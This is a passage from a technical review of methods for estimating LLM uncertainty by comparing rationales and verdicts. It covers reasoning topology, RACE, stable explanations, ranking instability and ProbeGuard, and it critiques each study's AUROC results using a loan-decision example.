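Some explanations have several linked steps and are hard to reduce to one reason. In *Understanding the Uncertainty of LLM Explanations*, Da, Liu and colleagues (2025) turn each explanation into a graph and compare the graphs, a method they call reasoning topology.

They prompt the model to list the sub-questions it needs to answer, to answer each one, and then to link the answers in the order in which it uses them. One of their examples asks what season it is in Canada when it is summer in Australia. The model places each country in a hemisphere, notes that the hemispheres are opposite, and infers that the seasons are too. Each answer becomes a node in the graph, and each sub-question becomes an edge leading to it. (The sample graph in their prompt nevertheless ends with the wrong season, summer.)

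Software matches the steps of two graphs in the way that gives the lowest total penalty, and that total is the distance between the graphs. The penalty for matching two steps is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings, so it is small for steps with similar wording. The penalty for leaving a step unmatched is larger if the step is unlike the others in its own graph. Da and colleagues compute the distance for every pair of graphs and use the variance of the distances as the uncertainty score.

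Variance is an odd choice, because it measures how much the distances differ from one another, not how large they are. Suppose two explanations are at distance 0 if they give the same reason and 1 if they don't. In the loan example, 8 of the 28 distances are 0 and 20 are 1, so the variance is 0.20. If all eight reasons were different, every distance would be 1 and the variance would be 0, just as it would be if all eight were identical. The mean distance would avoid this problem. The method also relies on embeddings, which handle negation poorly.

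Da and colleagues tested five models on yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) and grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), with ten explanations per question. They compared the score with faithfulness, meaning how far the final answer depends on the explanation. To measure faithfulness, they cut each explanation short at every step and asked the model to answer from what was left. If the model already gave its final answer after a step or two, the later steps had apparently made little difference, and faithfulness was low. They did not test whether the score predicted wrong answers.

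A good uncertainty score should fall as faithfulness rises, so the correlation should be negative. The table compares reasoning topology with the best of the four other methods in each test, which favors those methods. One of the four is the agreement measure of Tanneru and colleagues, which checks, for each step in one explanation, whether a step in the other implies it.

| Model | BoolQ: topology | BoolQ: best rival | GSM8K: topology | GSM8K: best rival |
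|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −0.03 | −0.12 | −0.35 | −0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | −0.29 | −0.22 | −0.22 | −0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.14 | −0.04 | −0.43 | −0.13 |
| Llama 3 8B | −0.24 | −0.08 | −0.14 | −0.08 |
| Phi-4 | 0.01 | −0.09 | 0.12 | −0.14 |

Reasoning topology did best in six of the ten tests, although Da and colleagues describe it as consistently better. Its strongest correlation with faithfulness, −0.43, accounts for only about 18% of the variation. The method depends on the model producing a usable graph, which Phi-4 and Llama 3 8B did least often. These results do not show whether the score would help a bank find mistaken verdicts, because an answer can depend on every step of an explanation and still be wrong.

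### Do raters agree about reasons?

Any measure of disagreement among reasons depends on a person or system to judge what each reason means. Beesetty's November 2026 study shows that a judge can be reliable about answers without being reliable about reasons.

Twelve models solved mathematics word problems in eleven languages. Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether each answer was correct and whether the model had noticed a necessary part of the problem but then dropped or misused it. Native speakers judged 179 of the same transcripts. Beesetty measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa between the native speakers and Claude was 0.932 for whether the answer was correct, but 0.093 for whether this failure was present. They agreed about the failure in 50.7% of 142 cases, compared with the 45.7% expected by chance.

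To test whether the failure was too vague to recognize, Beesetty had other native speakers judge the same 142 cases. On the 121 cases that both groups of people could decide, the kappa between the groups was 0.659, while neither group's kappa with Claude was above 0.094. Beesetty then gave the same Claude model the people's exact instructions, and its kappa with the later group rose from 0.147 to 0.636 on the 106 cases it could decide.

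The problem was therefore mostly in the original prompt. It defined the failure more broadly, had Claude look for evidence of several failures at once, and included no example. Both groups of people had read the same example, which may have made them agree more.

These raters classified single transcripts and did not judge whether two rationales gave the same reason, so the figures don't apply directly to rationale disagreement. But both tasks require interpreting reasoning, and a bank shouldn't trust a model to judge reasons just because it grades verdicts well. The bank could have two people independently label a sample of rationale pairs. If they agree with each other but not with the model, the bank should change the prompt or the model. If they disagree with each other, it needs a clearer definition of what counts as the same reason. Checking one model against another is not enough.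 On the failure, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed more with Claude's original judgments (0.333) than with those of either group of people (at most 0.090).

If software assigns only one reason to each rationale, its results need to be checked for whether they depend on which reason it looks for first. In Beesetty's data, 50.1% of the failed transcripts showed signs of more than one type of failure, and the software recorded whichever type it tested for first. Depending on the order of the tests, the share of failures assigned to the type that the native speakers had judged ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%. Suppose, similarly, that four loan rationales cite both debt and employment, and four cite only employment. Software that looks for debt first would report an even split, with an entropy of 0.69 nats. If it looked for employment first, it would assign the same reason to all eight, and the entropy would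 be 0.

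## Do reasons predict errors better than verdicts do?

Comparing reasons takes more work than comparing verdicts, so it is worthwhile only if it catches errors that a count of verdicts would miss. In studies that tested both on the same questions, comparing reasons mostly predicted errors better, typically by a few hundredths of AUROC. The size of the gain depends on the task, how researchers compare the reasons, and how they measure disagreement among verdicts.

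### How well verdicts do on their own

*When Models Hesitate* (Arana, Carandang and colleagues, 2026) tested verdict disagreement, which it calls answer instability. The study gave 130 prompts to each of four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5), for 520 prompt-model pairs. Fifty prompts were grade-school mathematics problems, 50 were multiple-choice questions on various subjects, and 30 were instructions with a formal constraint, such as writing a sentence about the weather without digits. Each model answered each prompt five times at a temperature of 0.7. The most common answer counted as the verdict, and the entropy of the five answers measured doubt.

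All five answers agreed on the verdict in 421 of the 520 cases, and 40 of those verdicts (9.5%) were wrong. In the 99 cases where the answers split, 61 verdicts (61.6%) were wrong. A system that referred every split case would therefore have a coverage of 81% and a selective risk of 9.5%, compared with an error rate of 19.4% without referral. It would catch 61 of the 101 errors using only the verdicts.

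Even one dissenting run in five is a strong warning. When Arana and colleagues loosened the cutoff to also accept cases split four to one, coverage rose to 94.2% and accuracy among the accepted cases fell from 90.5% to 84.2%. Those figures imply that there were about 69 such cases and that more than half of their verdicts were wrong.

AUROC was 0.799 for Claude Sonnet, 0.793 for GPT-4o mini, 0.750 for Claude Haiku and 0.643 for GPT-4o. The GPT-4o figure is uncertain (95% interval 0.514 to 0.768) because that model made few errors. By task, AUROC was 0.963 for the constraint prompts, 0.680 for mathematics and 0.656 for multiple choice.

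For the constraint prompts, software checked whether each response obeyed the constraint, and the entropy measured disagreement among the results of that check. The check already identifies the responses that fail, so the 0.963 is less impressive than it looks. The other two figures are a better guide to decisions, where no such check exists.

Verdicts can't reveal the 40 unanimous errors. Althoubi cites Tan and colleagues, who found that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 for errors that varied between samples, but 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, for errors that were the same in all fifteen samples. Reasons might help most with these errors, but the studies below score unanimous and split cases together.

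### RACE: comparing reasons and answers together

Wang and colleagues built RACE for reasoning models, which write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The model first answers once with the most likely token at every step. This is the main answer, and RACE estimates whether it is wrong. The model then answers five more times at a temperature of 1. A smaller model shortens each chain of reasoning to the steps that lead to its answer, and RACE adds up four scores:

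- **Reasoning consistency** measures how often the sampled rationales contradict the main one.
- **Answer uncertainty** is a version of semantic entropy called SINdex. It groups the sampled answers by their embeddings and adjusts each group's share according to how similar its members are.
- **Reasoning-answer alignment** measures how well the main rationale predicts the sampled answers. A language model reads the rationale, and the score is high if the sampled answers remain hard to predict.
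- **Internal coherence** is the share of names and other entities in the original reasoning that do not appear in the shortened version. A high share suggests that the model speculated a lot on the way to its answer.

The reasoning consistency score is

S = Σⱼ wⱼ × (average over the samples of the probability that step j contradicts the sampled rationale)

An entailment model estimates each probability. The weight wⱼ depends on how much attention step j receives when a language model processes the main answer, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose the main rationale for a loan rejection has two steps, "debt payments take 48% of income" with a weight of 0.7 and "the bank's limit is 40%" with a weight of 0.3. If two of the five sampled rationales clearly contradict the debt figure and none contradicts the limit, the score is 0.7 × 2/5, or 0.28.

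The score therefore counts only contradictions, not reasons that merely differ. If every run rejected the applicant and each gave a different valid reason, the score would be near 0. Decisions that several reasons each justify should then cause few false alarms, if the entailment model can tell different reasons from conflicting ones.

Wang and colleagues tested RACE on about 23,000 questions from four datasets. The questions in TriviaQA and NQ-Open are about facts, those in HotpotQA require combining several facts, and those in SQuAD are about a passage the model can read. The researchers used six reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, three smaller models trained on its output, GLM-Z1-9B and QwQ-32B) and an ordinary model, Qwen2.5-14B, which they tested with and without an instruction to think step by step. Another language model compared each main answer with the answer key.

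To find out what each part contributes, they ran the scores separately on HotpotQA for five of the models. The table gives each score's AUROC. The last column is for a version that compares the original, unshortened reasoning.

| Model | Answers alone | Reasons alone | All four scores | Unshortened reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek distilled, 7B | 0.745 | 0.750 | 0.776 | 0.612 |
| DeepSeek distilled, 8B | 0.750 | 0.755 | 0.786 | 0.585 |
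| DeepSeek distilled, 14B | 0.762 | 0.798 | 0.797 | 0.656 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 0.742 | 0.768 | 0.779 | 0.581 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.782 | 0.795 | 0.810 | 0.663 |

Reasons predicted errors better than answers did for all five models, by an average of 0.017, but by only 0.005 for the two smallest. The combined score beat answers alone by 0.028 to 0.038, but for the 14B model it was no better than reasons alone.

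The label "reasons alone" is slightly misleading because the shortened rationales can contain the verdict. In Wang and colleagues' example of how to shorten a chain of reasoning, the last step is "So the answer is: yes", followed by the answer in full. Two rationales that reach opposite verdicts would then contradict each other in their last step, even without a separate comparison of the answers. Disagreement among verdicts may therefore account for some of the success of reasons in predicting errors.

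A better test is to remove one part of the combined score and measure the change in AUROC. Removing reasoning consistency lowered AUROC by 0.020 to 0.033, even though the score still included answer uncertainty. Removing answer uncertainty lowered it by 0.002 to 0.022. The reasons therefore contained information that the answer score lacked, and removing them caused the larger drop for every model.

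The size of the advantage also depends on which answer measure is used for comparison. The version of SelfCheckGPT tested here uses the same entailment model that RACE applies to reasons, but uses it to look for contradictions between the main answer and the sampled ones. Its AUROC on HotpotQA was between 0.685 and 0.748 for these five models, and the reason measure scored 0.05 to 0.095 higher. Most of that lead disappears when the comparison is with SINdex, the stronger answer measure.

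### Why extraction matters

Comparing the full reasoning worked far worse than comparing answers. On SQuAD, it was no better than guessing for two of the models, and adding it to the answer score lowered the 14B model's AUROC from 0.738 to 0.581.

This probably happens because a reasoning model writes down ideas it later rejects. One run on a loan file might first call the income too low, then identify a second salary and drop the objection. Another run might include both salaries from the start. The two texts contradict each other even though both runs reach the same conclusion about the applicant's income. Long chains of reasoning contain many such passages, and an entailment model that compares the chains piece by piece can't tell which passages the reasoning model abandoned.

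Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to shorten the reasoning, using 2,000 examples written by a larger model. The larger model wrote six summaries of each chain. They kept the summaries from which it could recover the original answer, chose one of the most concise, and discarded it if the original text did not support every step. The trained model's summaries averaged 85 to 100 tokens.

The training mattered less than the shortening. With the same instructions but no training, Llama wrote summaries about four times as long, yet on NQ-Open the AUROC of the full score fell by about 0.01 or less for four of the five models. For QwQ-32B, it fell from 0.763 to 0.706. A bank could probably start by asking an ordinary model to extract the deciding steps. In ProbeGuard, Wang and colleagues also avoid full rationales and compare only each one's concluding claim.

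Shortening the reasoning could remove a useful warning, such as a doubt that the model raised and never resolved. RACE's internal coherence score is meant to catch some such warnings, but on its own it had an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.57.

Extracting and scoring reasons adds little time if a system already samples several answers. In a test with the 8B model, generating the additional samples added about 40% to the time needed for one response, and extracting and scoring the reasons raised the increase to 49%. Both RACE and the answer measure detected errors more accurately as the number of samples increased, up to about 11.

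### Does RACE hold up elsewhere?

Across the six reasoning models and four datasets, RACE had the highest AUROC in 23 of 24 comparisons. Its average lead over SINdex was about 0.03 on HotpotQA, TriviaQA and SQuAD, and 0.056 on NQ-Open. The exception was QwQ-32B on SQuAD, where RACE scored 0.774, SINdex 0.792 and plain semantic entropy 0.803.

*HalluGuard* (2026) introduces a rival detector and includes RACE among its baselines. On RAGTruth, a dataset of answers based on supplied documents, RACE beat semantic entropy by 0.711 to 0.665 for QwQ-32B. The two were nearly level for Mistral-7B, at 0.663 and 0.660, and semantic entropy did better for OPT-6.7B, an older model, by 0.702 to 0.643. QwQ-32B is the only one of the three trained to write long chains of reasoning. This fits the idea that reasons help mainly when a model uses them to work out much of its answer, but three models are too few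 to establish it.

### Averaging the verdicts that explanations lead to

Becker and Soatto used explanations in a different way in 2024. Instead of asking whether the explanations agree with one another, they asked which verdict each explanation supports. Their method, called stable explanations, has three steps:

1. Sample several explanations for the question. They used five.
2. Ask the model how likely it is that each explanation follows from the question, and use that probability as the explanation's weight.
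3. Add each explanation to the question in turn, read off the probability that the model now gives to every possible answer, and take the weighted average.

If ρₙ is the weight of explanation eₙ, the confidence in answer a to question q is

p(a | q) = Σₙ ρₙ p(a | q, eₙ) / Σₙ ρₙ

Suppose a model writes three explanations for a loan decision. The first cites high debt, follows from the file with probability 0.9, and leads the model to reject the applicant with probability 0.95. The second cites a short employment history, and its probabilities are 0.8 and 0.9. The third mentions a guarantor who appears nowhere in the file, and its probabilities are 0.1 and 0.2. A plain average of the rejection probabilities gives a confidence of 0.68 in rejection. Weighting each one by the probability that its explanation follows from the file gives 0.89, because the explanation with the invented guarantor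 gets little weight.

If one explanation cites debt and another cites employment history, the difference does not lower the confidence, because both lead to rejection. The stable-explanations method therefore tests whether explanations can help predict errors, but not whether disagreement among them does. It also needs the probabilities of the possible answers, which the model's text alone does not provide.

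Becker and Soatto tested the method with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo on five sets of multiple-choice questions: CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MedQA, and the professional law and conceptual physics parts of MMLU, a general exam. With GPT-4 Turbo, the method's average AUROC was 0.859, compared with 0.801 for agreement among five sampled verdicts and 0.797 for the model's answer probabilities without an explanation. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the figures were 0.800, 0.789 and 0.742. Two forms of stated confidence did worse with both models.

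They also tried a version that asks for step-by-step explanations, and its averages were nearly the same. With GPT-4 Turbo, the best AUROC on each dataset came from one of the two versions, but neither version beat verdict agreement on every dataset. The ordinary version scored slightly below it on MedQA and physics, and the step-by-step version scored below it on law (0.713 to 0.768). This matters because a bank would have to choose a version in advance.

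Becker and Soatto suggest that explanations help more with long, complex questions. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the method did slightly worse than the best alternative on the two datasets with the shortest questions. The GPT-4 Turbo results don't fit that pattern. The ordinary version of the method led the best alternative by 0.12 on CommonsenseQA, which has the shortest questions, but by only 0.014 on law, which has the longest.

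In separate tests of the method's parts with GPT-3.5 Turbo, averaging the answer probabilities over the explanations, without weights, gave an average AUROC of 0.805. Weighting each explanation by a judgment of how well it followed from the question raised this only to 0.811. Applying the same weights to a simple count of verdicts lowered the AUROC from 0.789 to 0.767. Most of the benefit therefore came from replacing a count of verdicts with probabilities conditioned on each explanation.

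### Having a model rank its own solutions

In *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty*, Chaudhury and colleagues measure whether a model is consistent in judging which of its own solutions is best. The model solves a problem five times, each time with a different instruction, such as to think aloud or to break the problem into parts. It then compares pairs of these solutions and picks the better one in each pair.

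Each trial uses four randomly chosen pairs that connect all five solutions. Software estimates a strength θ for every solution, such that solution i beats solution j with probability exp(θᵢ) / (exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ)). It converts these strengths into shares that add up to 1, with larger shares for stronger solutions. Five trials take 20 comparisons and produce five sets of shares.

Two scores come from the entropy of these shares. *Within-trial ambiguity* is the average entropy of the individual trials, and is high if no solution stands out. *Ranking instability* is the entropy of the averaged shares minus the within-trial ambiguity, and is high if the top solution changes from trial to trial.

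Suppose there are two solutions and two trials. If the shares are 0.9 and 0.1 in one trial and 0.1 and 0.9 in the other, the averaged shares are equal and have an entropy of 0.69 nats. Each trial alone has an entropy of 0.33, so the ambiguity is 0.33 and the instability is about 0.37. If each trial instead gives the two solutions equal shares, the ambiguity is 0.69 and the instability is 0.

Ranking instability is related to rationale disagreement but differs from it. If a model always preferred the rationale that calls an applicant's debt excessive to the one that calls it acceptable, its ranking would be stable even though the rationales contradict each other. Its ranking might also be unstable when two rationales give the same ground but one is clearer and the other more thorough.

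Chaudhury and colleagues tested five models on eight benchmarks. The table shows the AUROC on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. "Both" adds ranking instability to the entropy of the verdicts. Embedding distance measures how far apart the full texts of the five solutions are.

| Model | Ranking instability | Verdict disagreement | Both | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
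| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.789 | 0.816 | 0.843 | 0.720 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.640 | 0.759 | 0.784 | 0.546 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.529 | 0.694 | 0.718 | 0.460 |
| Amazon Nova Premier | 0.609 | 0.839 | 0.871 | 0.695 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.608 | 0.817 | 0.853 | 0.717 |

Ranking instability alone did worse than verdict disagreement for every model, but adding it to verdict disagreement improved the result by 0.024 to 0.036. The signal comes from the model's judgments. On a set of synthetic arithmetic problems, replacing those judgments with random choices lowered the average AUROC of ranking instability from 0.81 to 0.57.

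Chaudhury and colleagues also report the area under the curve of accuracy against coverage, where higher is better. The largest improvements over verdict disagreement were for weaker models on hard contest problems. The area rose from 0.584 to 0.718 for Amazon Nova Premier on one contest and from 0.208 to 0.328 for Qwen on another. These figures use the best of three ways to combine the scores, and each contest has only a few dozen problems.

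The combination hurt performance on HotpotQA, where the same measure fell from 0.839 to 0.742 for Claude and by 0.046 for DeepSeek-R1. Solutions to factual questions looked so alike that the models had almost no preference among them, so the rankings added only noise. RACE, which checks rationales for contradictions, improved on the answer measure on the same dataset, so reasons can help with factual questions even though asking a model which rationale it prefers did not. However, the two studies used different models.

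Embedding distance is the score in this study that comes closest to comparing reasons directly, and it was the weakest overall. It did best for DeepSeek-R1 on HotpotQA, where the rankings were uninformative. The test put it at a disadvantage in two ways. The test used full solutions, and RACE's results show how much that can hurt performance. The five solutions also followed five different instructions, so their texts would differ in style even if the mathematics were identical.

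### When variety goes with being right

For Claude on MATH-500, accuracy correlated negatively with ranking instability (−0.37) and positively with within-trial ambiguity (+0.42). Errors were more likely on problems where the winning solution kept changing, but less likely where several solutions remained in contention. A score that treated all variety as a sign of doubt would therefore miss part of the pattern.

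Chaudhury and colleagues suggest that the positive correlation reflects problems with several plausible routes to a solution, as in the original argument for self-consistency. A simpler explanation is that it could come partly from problems that the model solved the same way every time. In one of their own examples, all five solutions to an arithmetic problem were correct and used the same calculation, differing only in presentation. Within-trial ambiguity was 1.607, almost the maximum of 1.609 for five solutions, because the model had no basis for preferring one over another. The +0.42 correlation is therefore only weak evidence that different reasons are a good sign.

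### A definition that favors disagreement

The results above depend on what counts as an error. In their main tests, Chaudhury and colleagues called a case unreliable if any of the five answers was wrong. Under this definition, verdict disagreement can never raise a false alarm, because two different answers to a mathematics problem can't both be right. This helps explain why verdict disagreement had an AUROC of 1.00 for most models on the contest problems.

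They repeated some tests with looser definitions of an error. Under the loosest, a case counts as an error only if at most two of the five answers are right. This is closer to what a bank needs to know, since it would act on the most common verdict. Under this definition, combining verdict disagreement with within-trial ambiguity on MATH-500 gave no improvement over verdict disagreement alone for any of the five models. For Claude, AUROC was 0.775 for verdict disagreement alone and 0.760 for the combination. They did not report the same check for ranking instability, so its gain of about 0.03 might also shrink.

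### How much would a bank gain?

Averaged over the five models in the HotpotQA test, AUROC was 0.756 for answers, 0.773 for reasons and 0.790 for all of RACE's scores together. Suppose a bank has 1,000 applications, 100 of them with wrong verdicts, and refers the 200 most doubtful. If the doubt scores of right and wrong verdicts follow bell curves of equal width, the referred files would contain about 50 of the errors with answers alone, 53 with reasons alone and 56 with the combination. It would therefore be better to add reasons to a count of verdicts than to replace the count with them.

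In *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested 24 methods that need only a model's output, using four models and four dataset settings. One category was methods based on explanations. No method was best in every setting. Methods that compare candidate answers were generally effective, and those that combine several signals did well under most conditions.

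These tests all use questions with one accepted answer. Decisions about people differ in ways that could make reasons either more or less useful. One difference is the number of possible verdicts. If a model guesses at random, the chance that five runs all agree is 1 in 625 with five options, but 1 in 16 when the only options are approval and rejection. Verdict disagreement should therefore miss more guesses in yes-or-no decisions, leaving more that disagreement among reasons could catch.

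Loan decisions also differ from most of RACE's datasets in where the facts come from. HotpotQA, TriviaQA and NQ-Open require the model to recall facts, and two runs that recall different facts will often contradict each other. A loan file states most of the relevant facts, so the closest match among the datasets is SQuAD, which supplies a passage. On SQuAD, RACE's gains over SINdex were 0.02 to 0.07 for the four smaller reasoning models, but −0.018 for QwQ-32B and 0.007 for DeepSeek-R1, the two largest. If that pattern holds, a bank with a strong model and complete files may gain little from comparing reasons.

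Law questions are probably the benchmark most like casework in these studies, since they require applying rules to a described situation. Stable explanations gave mixed results on them. In the study by Chaudhury and colleagues, adding ranking instability to verdict disagreement changed AUROC on law questions by less than 0.01 for every model. Exam questions still differ from casework because they have a single correct option, while an applicant may fail several tests at once or be someone two loan officers would disagree about.

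The benchmarks also score only the verdict. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes using RACE when a model correctly rejects a loan application but cites the wrong regulatory clause. Flagging that case would count as a false alarm in these studies because the verdict was right, but a bank that must tell the applicant why it refused the loan would want to know that the cited clause was wrong.

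## What do reasons reveal when every sampled verdict is the same?

Unanimous cases are the hardest test for a warning signal because counting verdicts cannot show which of these decisions are more likely to be wrong. Any warning must come from something else, such as the reasons.

### How often unanimous verdicts are wrong

In *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (2026), three agents running on the same model answered medical questions. When all three agreed, they were wrong 22% of the time with Qwen3-32B and 23% with Llama 3.3 70B. After the agents consulted one another, unanimity rose from 68% to 94% of questions for Qwen and from 78% to 90% for Llama, and the error rate among unanimous answers rose to 29% for Qwen and 28% for Llama. A bank should therefore collect its sampled verdicts before sharing any run's answer with another run.

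In *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026), models answered each question eight times, with the options in different orders. When ordinary language models gave the same answer all eight times, that answer was wrong in 17.8% to 21.5% of cases.

Even when a model's sampled answers mostly agree, errors are more common on harder questions. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed sets of 50 answers to graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond. In 77% of GPT-4.1's sets, at least 80% of the answers agreed, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those sets. GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement in 62% of its sets, and its majority answer was wrong in 36% of those. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, tested two smaller models on the same questions. In the group of questions with the highest agreement, the most common answer was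 right 52.5% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B and 28.6% for Llama 3 8B.

### Reasoning makes wrong answers coincide

In September 2026, Althoubi tested how a reasoning mode affects a model's errors. Qwen3 models can run with this mode on or off using the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so any difference between the modes must come from the reasoning. Althoubi sampled eight answers to each of 1,171 problems in each mode, using an 8B and a 32B version (with 8 and 32 billion weights).

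The study measures how far wrong answers coincide with a collision index:

C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of wrong answers to a problem, and nₐ is the number of those that give answer a. The index is the chance that two wrong answers picked at random are the same. If four of five wrong answers are "12" and the other is "15", the index is (4 × 3 + 1 × 0) / (5 × 4), or 0.6.

| Problems | 8B, reasoning on | 8B, off | 32B, reasoning on | 32B, off |
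|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.509 | 0.379 | 0.487 | 0.297 |
| AIME (contest mathematics) | 0.263 | 0.141 | 0.193 | 0.096 |
| AMC (contest mathematics) | 0.253 | 0.218 | 0.594 | 0.163 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.771 | 0.650 | 0.744 | 0.609 |
| MMLU-Pro (general exam) | 0.748 | 0.601 | 0.771 | 0.590 |

The index was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons, with a median increase of 0.133. Some individual differences are within sampling error, so the evidence is mainly their consistency. Reasoning also solves many of the easier problems, so the two modes make errors on different problems. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on problems where each mode gave at least two wrong answers. The index was again higher with reasoning in all nine comparisons that had enough data, with a median increase of 0.124.

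Reasoning also reduced the average share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right, from 36.9% to 13.6%. A reasoning model is therefore wrong less often, but its wrong answers are more likely to match. The study does not show that reasoning makes unanimous wrong answers more common overall. Althoubi withdrew a direct measure of them because it depended on each mode's accuracy.

When a loan model can only approve or reject, each case has just one possible wrong verdict. Any two wrong verdicts on the same case therefore match, so the collision index is always 1, and whenever every run is wrong, the error is unanimous.

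Drawing more verdicts may not expose a wrong consensus. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used some runs to estimate how often a model chose each wrong answer to a question, then simulated independent draws with those frequencies. For five open-weight models, the simulation reproduced nearly all the agreement found in other runs where the majority answer was wrong. For GPT-4.1, it reproduced 81% to 93% on GPQA Diamond and 59% to 78% on AIME. Most of the agreement therefore came from a stable tendency to choose one wrong answer, which further sampling would repeat.

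### How ProbeGuard compares the reasons

Neither study examined whether the reasons behind matching wrong answers also match. Wang and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with ProbeGuard, which they built on a medical question-answering system from *From Conflict to Consensus* (2026). That system samples eight answers at a temperature of 0.7, each with an analysis before the final choice. If the answers differ, it searches a medical library for evidence on the disputed points and queries the model again, for up to eight rounds. A question counts as unanimous if all eight answers match in the first round, before any search.

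Wang and colleagues used three 8B models: Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical reasoning model. Most of their results are for Qwen3. The underlying system turns on Qwen3's reasoning mode only to write search queries, so the rationales are ordinary explanations rather than the long reasoning chains that Althoubi studied.

The first vote was unanimous on 59% of MedQA questions, and 100 of those 746 votes (13.4%) were wrong. The error rate among unanimous votes was 17.7% on the medical part of MMLU-Pro and 22.3% on MedMCQA, another set of medical exam questions. The vote was still unanimous on 29% of the expert-level questions in MedXpertQA, and 79.0% of those votes were wrong.

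ProbeGuard compares the concluding claims of rationales because full rationales often exceed its entailment model's 256-token limit, and discuss the same symptoms and options whether or not they agree. A fixed rule extracts each claim by keeping up to three of the last five sentences that contain a cue such as "therefore", "most likely" or "correct". If none of the five has a cue, the rule keeps the last sentence. Wang and colleagues fixed the rule before they looked at any rationales, and chose it over a language model partly because a model might smooth over inconsistencies while summarizing.

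For each pair of claims, the entailment model estimates the probability that the first entails the second and the probability that the second entails the first. The score is the average of the lower probability from each pair. Wang and colleagues call it rationale semantic entropy, although it rises with agreement. They also tried grouping the claims and computing an actual entropy, which did slightly worse on MedQA (0.578 AUROC, compared with 0.587).

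The extraction rule has a serious weakness, because a concluding sentence often repeats the verdict without the reason for it. In the paper's example, the extracted claim is only that option C most accurately describes what an antibody does. All eight claims in a unanimous case can match in this way even if the arguments before them differ. In the loan example, this would mean comparing eight versions of "therefore the application should be rejected" and leaving out debt, income and employment. ProbeGuard may therefore understate what a better comparison of reasons could detect.

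### Rationale agreement was weak on its own

The table shows how well each signal separated the 100 wrong unanimous votes on MedQA from the 646 right ones.

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Rationale agreement | 0.587 |
| Stated confidence | 0.599 |
| P(True) | 0.602 |
| Counter-evidence test | 0.642 |
| Sequence log-probability | 0.680 |
| Rationale agreement and counter-evidence test | 0.685 |
| Those two and log-probability | 0.730 |

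Rationale agreement had the lowest AUROC in the table. With only 100 errors, each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.03. Rationale agreement was therefore probably better than guessing, but we can't tell from these data whether it was worse than stated confidence or P(True). On the medical part of MMLU-Pro, its AUROC was 0.613.

Suppose a hospital referred the 149 most doubtful-looking of the 746 unanimous cases, about a fifth. Choosing 149 cases at random would catch about 20 of the 100 errors. If the scores of right and wrong votes follow bell curves of equal width, choosing by rationale agreement would catch about 28, and choosing by all three signals combined would catch about 45.

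**P(True)** comes from Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. In one more call, the model reads the question and a proposed answer and judges whether the answer is true or false. The score is the probability it assigns to "True". Kadavath and colleagues found that the score was more accurate if the model also saw several of its other answers, but this can't help much when those answers are all the same. Tan and colleagues found that P(True) is generally worse at detecting errors repeated in every sample than errors that vary. Across four models and two sets of questions, its AUROC was 0.53 to 0.75 for repeated errors and 0.67 to 0.85 for errors that varied.

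**Sequence log-probability** is the average logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote. It is higher when those tokens were more predictable to the model. It takes no extra calls if the service provides the probabilities. Log-probability alone did nearly as well as rationale agreement and the counter-evidence test together.

However, across all MedQA questions, split and unanimous, higher log-probability went with wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.400 for Qwen3 and 0.205 for Llama 3.1. This may be because the system's later rounds instruct the model to answer with lower entropy, which could make its text look more certain on the hardest questions. Althoubi found a similar reversal in the 8B version of Qwen3, where the probability of the answer itself predicted correctness with reasoning off and error with reasoning on. A bank would have to check whether higher probability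 goes with right or wrong answers in its own model.

### Why the reasons missed so many errors

ProbeGuard's design assumes that a model repeating an error has no consistent explanation for it. A case from Wang and colleagues contradicts this. A patient who has spent a week in the hospital after a stroke develops a fever, a cough and signs of pneumonia. The correct answer was *Staphylococcus aureus*, but in all eight runs the model blamed *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, relying on the usual pattern of pneumonia caught outside the hospital. None of the rationales took the hospital stay into account. Even a perfect comparison of them would have found no disagreement.

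Correct answers can also come with conflicting reasons. *The Consistency Illusion* (Wang and Yang, 2026) gives the example of three agents that correctly choose atropine for a dangerously slow heartbeat but explain its effect by three incompatible mechanisms. In the paper's tests on MedQA, agents voted without seeing one another's answers. Among agents that chose the same answer, software flagged about 11% of the matched reasoning steps as contradictory. Wang and Yang measured this separately from accuracy, so the figure does not show whether contradictions were more common when the answer was wrong.

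Letting the agents debate reduced the flagged contradictions to 3.5%, but some of that drop came from excluding questions on which no two agents agreed after the debate. The debate also made the agents' reasoning slightly less similar. As with verdicts, it is safer to collect the reasons before the runs exchange outputs.

### Searching for evidence against the verdict

ProbeGuard's other test brings in new information. For each unanimous question, it takes these steps:

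1. The model writes two to four search queries for evidence that might contradict the shared answer.
2. The system retrieves up to eight documents from its medical library.
3. The model answers the question eight more times with those documents. The prompt asks it to reconsider the answer, but to change it only if the evidence warrants it.

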